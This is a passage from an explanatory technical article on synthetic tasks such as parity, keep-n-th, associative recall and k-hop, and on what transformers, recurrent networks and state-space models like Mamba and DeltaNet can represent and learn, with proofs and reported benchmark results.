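# Parity, keep-n-th, associative recall and k-hop: synthetic tasks that test what sequence models can represent

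## What the four tasks ask and which models take them

A sequence model is a neural network that processes an ordered string of tokens (words, word fragments, digits) and produces an output at each position, most often a prediction of the next token. Language models are the best-known kind, and researchers judge them mainly by how well they predict real text. But real text draws on grammar, memory, arithmetic and general knowledge at once, so researchers can rarely tell from a poor score which part of the network's design is at fault.

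A synthetic task is an artificial problem in which a short rule generates random token sequences and determines the correct answer to each. The experimenter therefore knows every correct answer, can generate unlimited new examples, and can raise the difficulty one setting at a time. For instance, *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) makes a recall task harder by adding associations or lengthening the associated strings.

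The rule also fixes the chance level, the accuracy of a model that guesses without using the sequence. It is 50% with two equally likely answers and under 1% with 128. In *ParaRNN*, a study from Apple, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained small one-layer models on several such tasks. The recurrence inside Mamba-2, a model described below, scored 52% on a task with two answers and 1% on a task with 128, about what guessing would give.

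### The four tasks on short sequences

In parity, the model reports whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd (answer 1) or even (answer 0). For the sequence 1 0 1 1, the answer is 1 because there are three ones. Each new 1 reverses the answer, so a model that misses a single 1 gets the result wrong. The task needs only one bit of memory, so it isolates the difficulty of updating a state correctly at every step.

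In keep-n-th, the model returns the n-th token of a sequence, for a fixed n. With n = 3 and the sequence g b k a b d, the answer is k. The tokens alone don't determine the answer, so the model needs information about their positions.

Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) begins with a list of key-value pairs, then repeats the keys in a new order among filler tokens. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) illustrates it with the pairs B→0 and G→5. A full sequence might be B 0 G 5, then 7 G 3 B. The model should output 5 at the second G and 0 at the second B, and its outputs elsewhere are not scored. It has to store each value so that its key retrieves it (storage by content), and the amount to store grows with the number of pairs.

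The k-hop task chains lookups. In the sequence b d a b c a, the first lookup starts from the final a. The most recent earlier a is the third token, and b follows it, so the 1-hop answer is b. For 2-hop, the model continues from that b, finds the earlier b at the start of the sequence, and reports the token after it, d. The second lookup can't begin without the result of the first. Researchers also call the 1-hop version the induction-heads task.

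None of the four tasks perfectly isolates the resource it is meant to test. A recurrent model on keep-n-th must recognize the nth position and also hold the token until the end, and a model on MQAR must compare keys as well as store values.

### Attention, nonlinear recurrence and state-space models

The models tested on these tasks have the same basic structure. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, one or more layers transform the vectors, and an output layer turns the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The part of a layer that moves information between positions is called the sequence mixer, and the model families differ in which mixer they use.

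Attention is the mixer of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. From the vector at each position i it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using learned matrices. It then compares the query with the key at every position up to i and averages the values accordingly:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_\ell}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

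A close match between query and key gives a large weight $\alpha_{ij}$, so the operation resembles a lookup by content. The weights do not encode token order, so transformers add a positional encoding that marks each token's position. Each position is compared with all earlier ones, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

A recurrent model processes tokens in order and carries forward a state, a fixed-size set of numbers. The basic contrast in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026), an Oxford thesis, is that a transformer maintains N vectors for an input of N tokens, while a recurrent model must pass everything it will need later through that one state.

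The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM) are the classic nonlinear recurrent networks. A GRU updates its state $h$ as follows, where $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range 0 to 1, $\phi$ is another nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

$$z_t = \sigma(A_z h_{t-1} + B_z x_t + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(A_r h_{t-1} + B_r x_t + b_r)$$

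$$c_t = \phi(A_c (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + B_c x_t + b_c), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot c_t$$

The vector $c_t$ is a candidate for the new state. The gate $z_t$ controls, entry by entry, how much of the old state the candidate replaces, and $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. An LSTM works similarly but carries two vectors, one for storage and one that the rest of the network uses. In both, the gates depend on the old state as well as the current token, so how the network processes a token can depend on what it has already stored.

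State-space models give up that dependence. Their update is

$$h_t = A(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + B(x_t)\, x_t$$

where the token may influence A and B but the old state may not. When the state is a single number, A is a single number too, the multiplier. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, write the recurrence out in full, and the result shows what the multiplier does: the contribution of an early token to the current state equals its original contribution times the product of all multipliers since. A multiplier of 1 preserves the old content and 0 erases it. At 0.9, about half a percent remains after 50 tokens. At −1 the content keeps its size and changes sign at every step. Anything larger than 1 in size makes the state grow without limit, so designers rule it out. For a larger state, A is a matrix and its eigenvalues take the part of the multiplier: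 each is the factor by which A scales one component of the state.

The members of the family differ in whether the token sets the multiplier and in the values open to it.

| Model | Does the current token set the multiplier? | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | No, it stays the same at every step | Size up to 1, including negative and complex numbers |
| Mamba | Yes, separately for each component of the state | Between 0 and 1 |
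| Mamba-2 | Yes, one number for a whole block of the state | Between 0 and 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes, and the token also selects the component to erase | Between 0 and 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended | Same as above | Between −1 and 1 |

Mamba's multiplier is $e^{-\lambda \Delta(x_t)}$, where $\lambda$ is a learned positive number and $\Delta(x_t)$ is a positive step size that the model computes from the token. A step size near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, and a very large one erases it.

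Mamba also surrounds its recurrence with a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and a gate, which multiplies the output by a function of the current token. Huang and colleagues prove that with both parts, even S4D, whose multipliers don't depend on the token, can solve MQAR in one layer. Because these parts can change what a layer can solve, it matters whether a score for "Mamba" describes the recurrence alone or the whole layer.

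### Why the recurrences became linear

A GRU or LSTM is slow to train because each state has to wait for the one before it. A sequence of 2,048 tokens takes 2,048 steps in a row, however many processors are available. A linear update removes the wait, because two linear updates in succession make another linear update. Writing $b_t$ for the input term $B(x_t)x_t$, and $A_t$ for $A(x_t)$:

$$h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\, h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

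A processor can compute both bracketed terms without knowing $h_0$. Meanwhile, other processors merge the updates for tokens 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The next round merges the pairs into groups of four, and after 11 rounds the merged updates cover all 2,048 tokens. This method is called a parallel scan. It does not apply directly to GRUs, because two successive GRU updates do not combine into a single GRU update.

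The scan is also efficient only if products of A take little compute. Multiplying two dense matrices takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the state size, so S4D and Mamba use diagonal matrices, which give each state component its own multiplier and do not mix the components.

Some researchers feared that models with linear updates could no longer compute what a GRU can. Danieli and colleagues share this view. They describe linearity as "dictated by necessity rather than choice" and present a way to compute nonlinear updates in parallel. Their method treats all the GRU updates in a sequence as one large system of equations. It starts from a guess at every state, replaces each update with a linear approximation near the guess, solves the linear system with a parallel scan, and repeats. Three repetitions were enough for their GRU and LSTM, with speed-ups of up to 665 times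 over step-by-step computation, and they trained versions with seven billion parameters. They had to make the state matrices diagonal, so their cells are simpler than the originals.

Linearity limits recurrent models less than feared. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, a linear recurrent model built from the extended Gated DeltaNet, and a hybrid of the two. The linear model stayed almost perfect at following a series of swaps as the number of swaps grew, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. The transformer was better at looking up one entry in a long list of bits, where it stayed perfect and the linear model got worse as the list grew. The hybrid did well on both tasks. The linear model's weakness at lookup comes from the fixed size of its state, so GRUs and LSTMs share it. Large hybrid language models now combine the two kinds of layer largely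 because their strengths are complementary.

### Expressivity, learnability and length generalization

Saying a model "can do" a task can mean at least three things. Expressivity means some setting of the model's weights computes the task. Learnability means training finds such a setting. Length generalization means the trained model still answers correctly on sequences longer than those in training.

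Researchers establish expressivity by proof. To show that a model can represent a task, they can write down suitable weights by hand, as Huang and colleagues do for Mamba on MQAR. This shows that a model of that size is large enough, though a smaller one might also work, and their theory doesn't cover whether training would find such weights. To show that a model can't represent a task, a proof has to rule out all possible weights. A large enough network can store the answers to any finite set of sequences, so these proofs either keep the network fixed while the sequences grow or measure how fast the network has to grow with them. Bhattamishra proves a growth rate for Index Lookup, a relative of keep-n-th in which a number at the end of the sequence gives the position to report. The size a one-layer transformer needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the sequence length, while any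 recurrent or state-space model needs a state that grows in proportion to the length. Some proofs also depend on unproved conjectures. For example, the theorem that a transformer of fixed depth cannot follow arbitrarily long series of swaps assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ.

A failed training run is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that the model didn't learn the task. According to Bhattamishra, there may be too few examples to identify the right rule, finding good weights may be computationally too hard, or the model may have no good weights to find. The survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes a further problem with recurrent networks. Training sends an error signal backwards through every step of the sequence, and the signal fades over many steps. A GRU that could compute a task may therefore never learn it from long sequences.

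Success is more informative than failure, because a trained model that solves a task perfectly shows that suitable weights exist, at least for the lengths tested. Many experimenters therefore report the best of several runs with different random starting points. Danieli and colleagues used three runs, and Huang and colleagues used seven in their MQAR experiments. The best run is the right result for judging whether a model can learn a task at all, but it doesn't show how often training fails.

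Length generalization matters because a model can pass at one length by a method that fails at others. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, trained linear recurrent models on parity with sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on up to 256. Models with multipliers between 0 and 1 did no better than chance, and models whose multipliers could reach −1 scored perfectly. The longer test is harder even for a model that uses the right method, because a multiplier of −0.99 instead of −1 leaves two thirds of the state after 40 steps and less than a tenth after 256. For MQAR, *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* trains at length 256 and tests at up to eight times that. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, compare Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, on counting and state-tracking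 tasks, and find that xLSTM solves both kinds well beyond its training length. Danieli and colleagues trained and tested at 100 tokens, so their scores don't show how the models perform on longer sequences.

### From copying to recall, 2014 to 2022

The modern tasks descend from experiments on memory. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) attached an external memory to a neural network and compared it with an ordinary LSTM on what they called simple algorithmic tasks. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that the term refers to tasks where a simple program can calculate the target output from the input.

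In the copy task, the models received between 1 and 20 random eight-bit vectors and had to reproduce them. Both learned to do this, but the LSTM failed on sequences much longer than 20, while the network with external memory still copied 120 vectors with few errors, the worst being one vector that it output twice. In associative recall, the models received a list of two to six items, then one of those items again, and had to output the item that followed it in the list. This is the 1-hop rule applied to groups of vectors. The network with external memory reached almost zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, and the LSTM had not done so after a million. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used a simpler version of associative recall, with letters as keys and digits as values.

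Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used recall to find out why state-space models trailed transformers on language. In their associative recall task the sequence a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a requires the answer 2. Their other task, which they called induction head, requires the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. This is narrower than the later task of the same name, in which any token can serve as the cue. They trained two-layer models on both:

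| Task | Chance level | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Gated State Spaces, another state-space model of the time, scored close to chance on induction head, but S4D's 86% on recall is far above chance and shows that it could partly do the task. Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state-space models had trouble remembering a token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed H3, a new state-space layer, to do both.

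Simran Arora and colleagues later made associative recall harder by replacing the single question at the end with many, which gave multi-query associative recall (MQAR). Clayton Sanford and colleagues made the induction-heads lookup harder by extending it to k hops. In a separate line of work, Huang and colleagues created keep-n-th by generalizing a task by David Chiang and Peter Cholak in which the model returns the first token. In 2025 Danieli and colleagues tested the same set of one-layer models on all four tasks.

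## Parity in recurrent and state-space models

The parity of a string of bits $x_1, \dots, x_t$ is their sum modulo 2, the remainder after division by 2:

$$y_t = (x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_t) \bmod 2$$

A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can compute it. The machine starts in "even", stays put when it reads a 0, and changes to the other state when it reads a 1. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare it to a light switch, which a 1 flips and a 0 leaves alone. On the input 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, the machine goes through these states:

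| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after the token | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | odd | even | even |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The machine ends in the state "even", so the answer is 0. It doesn't use the count in the last row, because one bit of memory is enough for a sequence of any length.

### Why the multiplier must reach −1

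Take a linear recurrence whose state is a single number, $h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$. Suppose the state equals $p$ whenever the number of ones so far is even, and a different value $q$ whenever it is odd. Reading a 1 must turn $p$ into $q$ and $q$ into $p$:

$$a(1)\,p + b(1) = q, \qquad a(1)\,q + b(1) = p$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $a(1)(p - q) = -(p - q)$. Since $p$ and $q$ differ, $a(1) = -1$. Reading a 0 must leave both values unchanged, so the same subtraction gives $a(0) = 1$.

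With $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, the update on a 1 becomes $h_t = 1 - h_{t-1}$, which is the solution Grazzi and colleagues give. With $p = 1$ and $q = -1$, the added terms disappear and each 1 changes the sign of the state. The argument also holds for larger states, where $p$ and $q$ are vectors and $a(1)$ is a matrix. The matrix must reverse the sign of $p - q$, so −1 must be one of its eigenvalues.

The multiplier therefore has to depend on the token and be able to go negative. Mamba's multipliers depend on the token but stay between 0 and 1. S4D can have a multiplier of −1, but it applies the same one at every step, so its state flips sign on zeros as well as ones.

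The range of Mamba's multiplier allows two other operations on a stored bit. A multiplier of 1 keeps the bit, and a multiplier of 0 erases it so that the added term can write a new one. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) tested both operations with a task in which the model has to report the bit from the latest "write" instruction. A small one-layer Mamba reached zero errors after about 1,400 training steps. Mamba can't flip a bit by erasing and rewriting it, because the new value depends on the old one and Mamba computes the added term from the current token alone.

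### Counting the ones instead

A model with non-negative multipliers can still try another method. It sets the multiplier to 1, adds 1 to the state for every 1 it reads, and leaves the parity to the output layer. On the example above, the state follows the bottom row of the table and ends at 4, and the output layer has to turn 4 into "even". The layer needs a periodic function for this, such as

$$y_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos \pi h_t\right)$$

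which is 0 for even $h_t$ and 1 for odd $h_t$.

Computing parity by counting breaks down on longer sequences because the count grows. After $t$ tokens the state needs up to $\log_2(t+1)$ bits, while the two-state machine needs only one. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows that state-space models with unbounded precision can count, while those with a fixed number of bits recognize only patterns that a finite-state machine can recognize.

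The output layer is a bigger obstacle in practice because it has no cosine. A layer of $k$ rectified linear units, the usual building block, turns a single number into a curve of at most $k + 1$ straight pieces. The correct answers for counts 0 to $n$ alternate between two values, so the curve needs at least $n$ pieces. A model trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens may learn a zigzag that is right up to 40, but nothing in its training data makes the zigzag continue past that. Most models also rescale the state vector to a standard size before the output layer, which makes large neighboring counts such as 1,000 and 1,001 nearly identical. Sarrof and colleagues name this rescaling as one reason a model can hold a count but be unable to read off its parity.

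The third weak point is Mamba's multiplier, which can approach 1 but never reach it. With a multiplier of 0.99, the 41st consecutive 1 raises the state by 0.67, and the 257th raises it by only 0.08.

### How a nonlinear cell flips its state

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) can flip a bit with a single-number state. Let +1 stand for "even" and −1 for "odd", and choose these weights in the GRU equations from the previous section, with tanh as the function $\phi$ and the reset gate $r_t$ held at about 1:

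$$z_t = \sigma(40 x_t - 20), \qquad c_t = \tanh(-5 h_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\, c_t$$

When the token is 0, the gate $z_t$ is about two billionths, too small to change a 32-bit number near 1, so the state stays the same. When the token is 1, the gate is practically 1, so the candidate $c_t$ replaces the state. The candidate is $\tanh(-5) = -0.9999$ if the state was +1, and +0.9999 if it was −1.

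The cell also corrects errors in its state. If the state has drifted to 0.8, the next flip gives $\tanh(-4) = -0.9993$, almost back to full size. The factor −5 would make a linear recurrence grow without bound, but tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A linear recurrence has no such correction, so a multiplier of −0.99 shrinks the state by 1% with every flip.

The simplest recurrent network, which has no gates, applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the old state and the token. One such unit can't compute parity, because no single threshold separates "exactly one of the two is 1" from the other cases. Two units are enough. One switches on when the token is 1 and the stored parity is 0, the other switches on when the token is 0 and the stored parity is 1, and their sum is the new parity. Merrill and colleagues prove more generally that one layer with a sign function inside the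 recurrence can simulate any finite-state machine.

### Proofs for models with many layers

The swap derivation assumes a single layer, with one state value for "even" and one for "odd". It doesn't rule out a deeper model, which might use many different values for each answer. Sarrof and colleagues prove more generally that no state-space model with only non-negative multipliers can solve parity at all lengths with finite precision, by which they mean a fixed number of digits after the decimal point.

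In their proof, the model's input is all ones, so every step applies the same multiplier. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 and each token adds 1. The state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on toward 2, and with ten binary digits after the point it stops changing after about a dozen steps. The output is then constant, while the correct answer keeps alternating between 1 and 0. More layers don't help, because the next layer receives a constant input and settles in the same way. With a multiplier of 1, the state keeps growing, but the rescaling step makes the output converge.

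Grazzi and colleagues also prove a result for models whose matrices mix the components of the state. One such model is DeltaNet, which for each token picks a direction in the state and shrinks the content stored along it. They prove that, to solve parity, such a model must have at least one layer whose matrix has a negative or non-real eigenvalue for some token.

This leaves open whether the two requirements could be met in different layers, with a Mamba layer supplying the dependence on the token and an S4D layer the negative multipliers. Both kinds of layer already run efficiently. The all-ones input doesn't rule out this combination, because an S4D layer with a multiplier of −1 alternates on it exactly as parity does. In *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) therefore use inputs that repeat a block of zeros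 followed by an odd number of ones, the simplest being 0 1 0 1 0 1. Each block flips the parity, but the product of Mamba's multipliers over a block is still non-negative, so Mamba's state settles from one block to the next. A fixed S4D multiplier could make the state flip in step with blocks of one length, but the model would have to handle every block length.

Khavari and colleagues conclude that a stack of Mamba and S4D layers can't solve parity in finite precision, even with skip connections. Their proof covers only diagonal matrices and leaves out the rescaling between layers. For diagonal models, it generalizes the conclusion of the swap derivation that the same recurrence must be able to go negative and depend on the token.

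### Measured accuracy on parity

Khavari and colleagues trained four small models on sequences of 8 bits and tested them on sequences of up to 10,000:

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 100% | 100% |
| S4D, two layers | 99.7% | 50% |
| Mamba, two layers | 100% | 50% |
| One model with both S4D and Mamba layers | 100% | 50% |

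The training scores mean little, because there are only 256 different strings of 8 bits and a model can memorize the answers. The longer sequences test whether a model learned the rule. Only the plain recurrent network did, and the other three scored no better than chance.

The decline is sometimes more gradual. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) trained models at length 16 and tested them at lengths up to 64. The plain recurrent network scored 1.000 at every length in all five runs. One of the Mamba runs scored 0.999 at length 16, 0.884 at 32, 0.802 at 48 and 0.696 at 64. An approximate method, such as counting with an imperfect zigzag, should produce this pattern.

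Sarrof and colleagues tested a broader prediction of their theory, that Mamba can handle exactly those finite-state languages that involve no counting modulo a number, called star-free languages. They trained Mamba on 27 artificial languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of 51 to 100. They counted a string as correct only if the model predicted the possible next symbols at every position. Mamba generalized perfectly on the 11 star-free languages and did poorly on the 7 other finite-state ones, which include parity. An earlier study had found that the long short-term memory (LSTM) network solves all 27.

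The remaining nine languages, such as strings with as many *b*s as *a*s, require an unlimited count. Mamba learned them at the training lengths but lost accuracy on longer strings. These languages don't need a periodic output layer, so the results suggest that storing a growing count is fragile on its own.

Grazzi and colleagues changed only the multipliers. Mamba computes a multiplier $s$ between 0 and 1, and their version uses $2s - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. In DeltaNet, they doubled the amount the model subtracts along the chosen direction, so it can reverse the content there as well as erase it. Neither change adds computation. They trained two-layer models for 100,000 steps on the parity test described earlier, which uses up to 40 tokens in training and up to 256 in testing, with three random initializations for each of several learning rates.

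Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers. The table gives the best of three runs and includes a second task, arithmetic modulo 5, for which the models had three layers. xLSTM has two kinds of layer, the mLSTM, which has a linear recurrence, and the sLSTM, which has a nonlinear one.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|
| mLSTM | 0.087 | 0.040 |
| sLSTM | 1.000 | 0.787 |
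| Mamba, multipliers from 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, multipliers from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, multipliers from 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, multipliers from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

On parity, the median of the three runs was also at least 0.999 for both extended models, so their success didn't depend on a lucky start. The proofs show only that negative or complex multipliers are necessary. The experiment shows that ordinary training finds the solution once the model can represent it.

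Arithmetic modulo 5 is harder because the state has to cycle through five values. On a constant input, a real multiplier can make the state alternate between at most two values. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that isn't a power of two needs complex eigenvalues, which rotate the state. Counting modulo 3, for example, takes a rotation of 120 degrees per token. Extended Mamba can't rotate its state, and its score stayed low. In extended DeltaNet, each matrix can be a reflection, and two reflections in a row make a rotation.

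### Composing permutations

Flipping a switch is equivalent to swapping two objects. With more objects, each update is a permutation, and the task is to track the arrangement after many updates, as in "swap balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2". Merrill and colleagues show that the same structure appears in program code that swaps entries of a list, stories where people trade coins, and chess games in which each move is written only as its starting and target squares.

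They measured the difficulty with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a number of layers that is fixed for all input lengths, a size that grows at most polynomially with input length, and gates that can test whether at least $k$ inputs are 1. Parity is in TC⁰ because one layer of gates can test whether the input has at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 ones and so on, and the next layers can check whether the largest number that passed is odd.

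Merrill and colleagues prove that S4 (which S4D simplifies) and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems in TC⁰. The state at any step is a sum of earlier inputs, each multiplied by the product of all the multipliers applied since. For S4 these products are powers of one fixed matrix, and for Mamba they are products of ordinary numbers. TC⁰ circuits can compute both kinds of product and the sum. They apparently cannot compute products of arbitrary matrices that change from token to token.

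Composing permutations of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most researchers believe, S4 and Mamba can't solve it for every input length with a fixed number of layers. With four or fewer objects, a circuit can solve the problem with a few rounds of counting, as it does for parity.

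The TC⁰ result therefore doesn't explain why Mamba fails at parity. Its proof also lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the length, as a running count requires, while Grazzi and colleagues allow only a fixed number. Sarrof and colleagues also allow enough bits for the count, but in their setting the rescaling step hides whether it is odd or even. Mamba can't compute parity because of the range of its multipliers, but even with negative multipliers, no model with a fixed number of diagonal layers would be able to track permutations of five objects.

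To test this, Merrill and colleagues used three tasks with 60 possible updates each: addition modulo 60, updates whose order matters but which still reduce to rounds of counting, and the 60 even permutations of five objects. They trained models on sequences of one length at a time, up to about 20 updates, and recorded the smallest number of layers that got more than 90% of test sequences entirely right. A recurrent network needed one layer at every length. S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew on the second and third tasks. The second task is in TC⁰, so these models aren't guaranteed to learn every problem in that class.

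A linear model also tracked permutations of five objects with one layer. Merrill and colleagues changed S4 so that each token selects a full matrix, and a permutation of five objects is a five-by-five matrix that rearranges the entries of the state. A model can still merge these updates in parallel, but it has to multiply full matrices, and the computation this takes limits the method's usefulness in large models.

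Extended DeltaNet needs less computation because each of its matrices changes a vector along only one direction. Swapping two entries of a vector keeps their sum the same and reverses the sign of their difference, so a swap is one reflection. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 32 updates and tested them on up to 500. When every update was a single swap or no change, a one-layer DeltaNet with multipliers down to −1 learned the task fully. The original DeltaNet, with five layers, worked only slightly beyond the training length, and Mamba did poorly with either range of multipliers.

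With arbitrary permutations of five objects, no model got a single sequence of 30 updates entirely right. Such a permutation can require four swaps, and DeltaNet performs one swap per token in each layer. When Grazzi and colleagues spread each permutation over four tokens, the five-layer extended DeltaNet stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations, although one training run failed.

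### Architectures that build in the flip

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 include the missing operation. The recurrent layers of Olmo Hybrid use Gated DeltaNet with multipliers as low as −1. Khavari and colleagues describe DeltaProduct, a 2025 extension of DeltaNet that applies several reflections per token, so one token can rotate the state or carry out a larger permutation. Each additional reflection makes the layer slower.

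Other designs use rotation directly. Multiplying the state by a complex number $\alpha e^{i\theta}$ shrinks it by the factor $\alpha$ and turns it by the angle $\theta$, and a half turn is multiplication by −1. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) added rotations to gated linear attention, a linear recurrent model whose multipliers lie between 0 and 1. The model computes an angle from the tokens at each step and adds the angles up. With one layer, it learned parity and still answered correctly on sequences longer than those in training. Without rotation, or with the same rotation at every step, it failed even at the training length.

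The rotating model in effect counts the ones. If each 1 adds a half turn and each 0 adds nothing, the total angle is the count times 180 degrees. The sine and cosine of that angle give a periodic readout of the count, which an ordinary output layer has to approximate.

Mamba-3 has such rotations as a standard part of its recurrence. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, gave the state complex values and made the angle depend on the token, and the model solved their arithmetic tasks almost perfectly. Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without rotation did no better than guessing. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) separates the effect of having a rotation from the effect of choosing its angle by token. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100:

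| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 36.8 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.0 | 0.8 | 49.0 |
| Mamba-3 with a fixed rotation | 4.1 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

The version with a fixed rotation fails at parity, even though its multipliers are complex and their size changes with the token. The rotation itself has to depend on the token, just as the swap derivation requires −1 for a 1 and +1 for a 0. Arithmetic is less clear-cut, since the models without a token-dependent rotation scored well above chance on it, whereas Lahoti and colleagues report near-chance scores on their own arithmetic tasks.

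A rotation preserves the size of the state, but errors in its angle accumulate. If a model learns to turn the state by 178.2 degrees for each 1, which is 1% short of a half turn, the error reaches 90 degrees after 50 ones, and the state lies halfway between "even" and "odd". If the matrices can also shrink or grow the state, errors in its size can accumulate too. Grazzi and colleagues trained a model that learned a full matrix for each token. In some settings, its accuracy on permutations dropped sharply beyond a certain length, probably because the matrices slightly changed the size of the state at each step.

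A nonlinear cell removes such errors at every flip, which is one reason to find ways to train GRUs and LSTMs in parallel, as ParaRNN does. Linear models don't need such a method. Mamba-3 and the extended DeltaNet are as easy to train in parallel as their predecessors. Large hybrid language models already use Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, but the original versions of both lack the flip.

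## Parity in attention models

An attention layer's output at each position is a weighted average over tokens, rather than a running state that flips at each 1. The simplest useful average gives every token the same weight. For a string of $n$ bits with $k$ ones, this average is the fraction of ones, $k/n$. A later layer that also receives $n$ can compute $k$ and check whether it is odd, but it must read the fraction more precisely as the string gets longer.

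### Why the margin shrinks

Changing one 0 to a 1 in a string of $n$ bits raises the fraction of 1s by $1/n$ and reverses the parity. Fractions of 0.4 and 0.5 therefore have opposite parities in a 10-bit string, as do 0.500 and 0.501 in a 1,000-bit string.

The later layers of a trained network have a limited slope. If the slope is at most $L$, the outputs for neighboring counts differ by at most $L/n$, because their inputs differ by $1/n$. The two outputs must fall on opposite sides of the threshold between "odd" and "even", so both lie within $L/n$ of it. With $L = 10$, this margin is at most 1 for 10 bits and at most 0.01 for 1,000 bits.

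Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that unequal attention weights and additional layers don't remove the problem. If all attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the weight on any one token is at most $e^{2B}/n$, so changing one token moves the first layer's output at every other position by at most a constant divided by $n$. In the second layer, the changed position still carries a large difference, but its weight is again at most $e^{2B}/n$, and the other positions have changed only slightly. The same argument applies to any fixed number of layers and heads (a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer).

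Changing one bit of a string reverses its parity, but an attention model's outputs for the two strings become nearly equal as the strings get longer. Hahn concludes that the model's cross-entropy, the usual training loss, approaches that of a model that ignores the string. A recurrent network that follows the two-state machine doesn't have this problem, because changing one bit changes its final state by the same amount however long the string is.

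The theorem limits a model's confidence but not its accuracy. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 has a poor cross-entropy but 100% accuracy. Hahn did prove a limit on accuracy for hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. Setting a small share of the bits to suitable values makes such a model ignore nearly all the others, and flipping an ignored bit changes the parity but not the output. Ordinary attention has no such accuracy limit on parity.

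### An exact solution with two layers

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives weights for a transformer with two layers and two heads that computes parity correctly at every length. The idea comes from a 1986 network by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, which compares the number of 1s, $k$, with every number from 1 to the input length $n$. In the transformer, each position $i$ compares $k$ with $i$.

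The string starts with a marker token at position 0, and $n$ now includes the marker. Each position also carries two position signals: the fraction $i/n$, and $\cos(i\pi)$, which is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The computation has three steps:

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions equally. This gives every position the fraction of ones, $k/n$, and also $1/n$, which is the marker's share of the average.
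2. The feedforward part of the first layer, which processes each position separately, computes
$$f_i = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)\Big]$$
This equals $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else.
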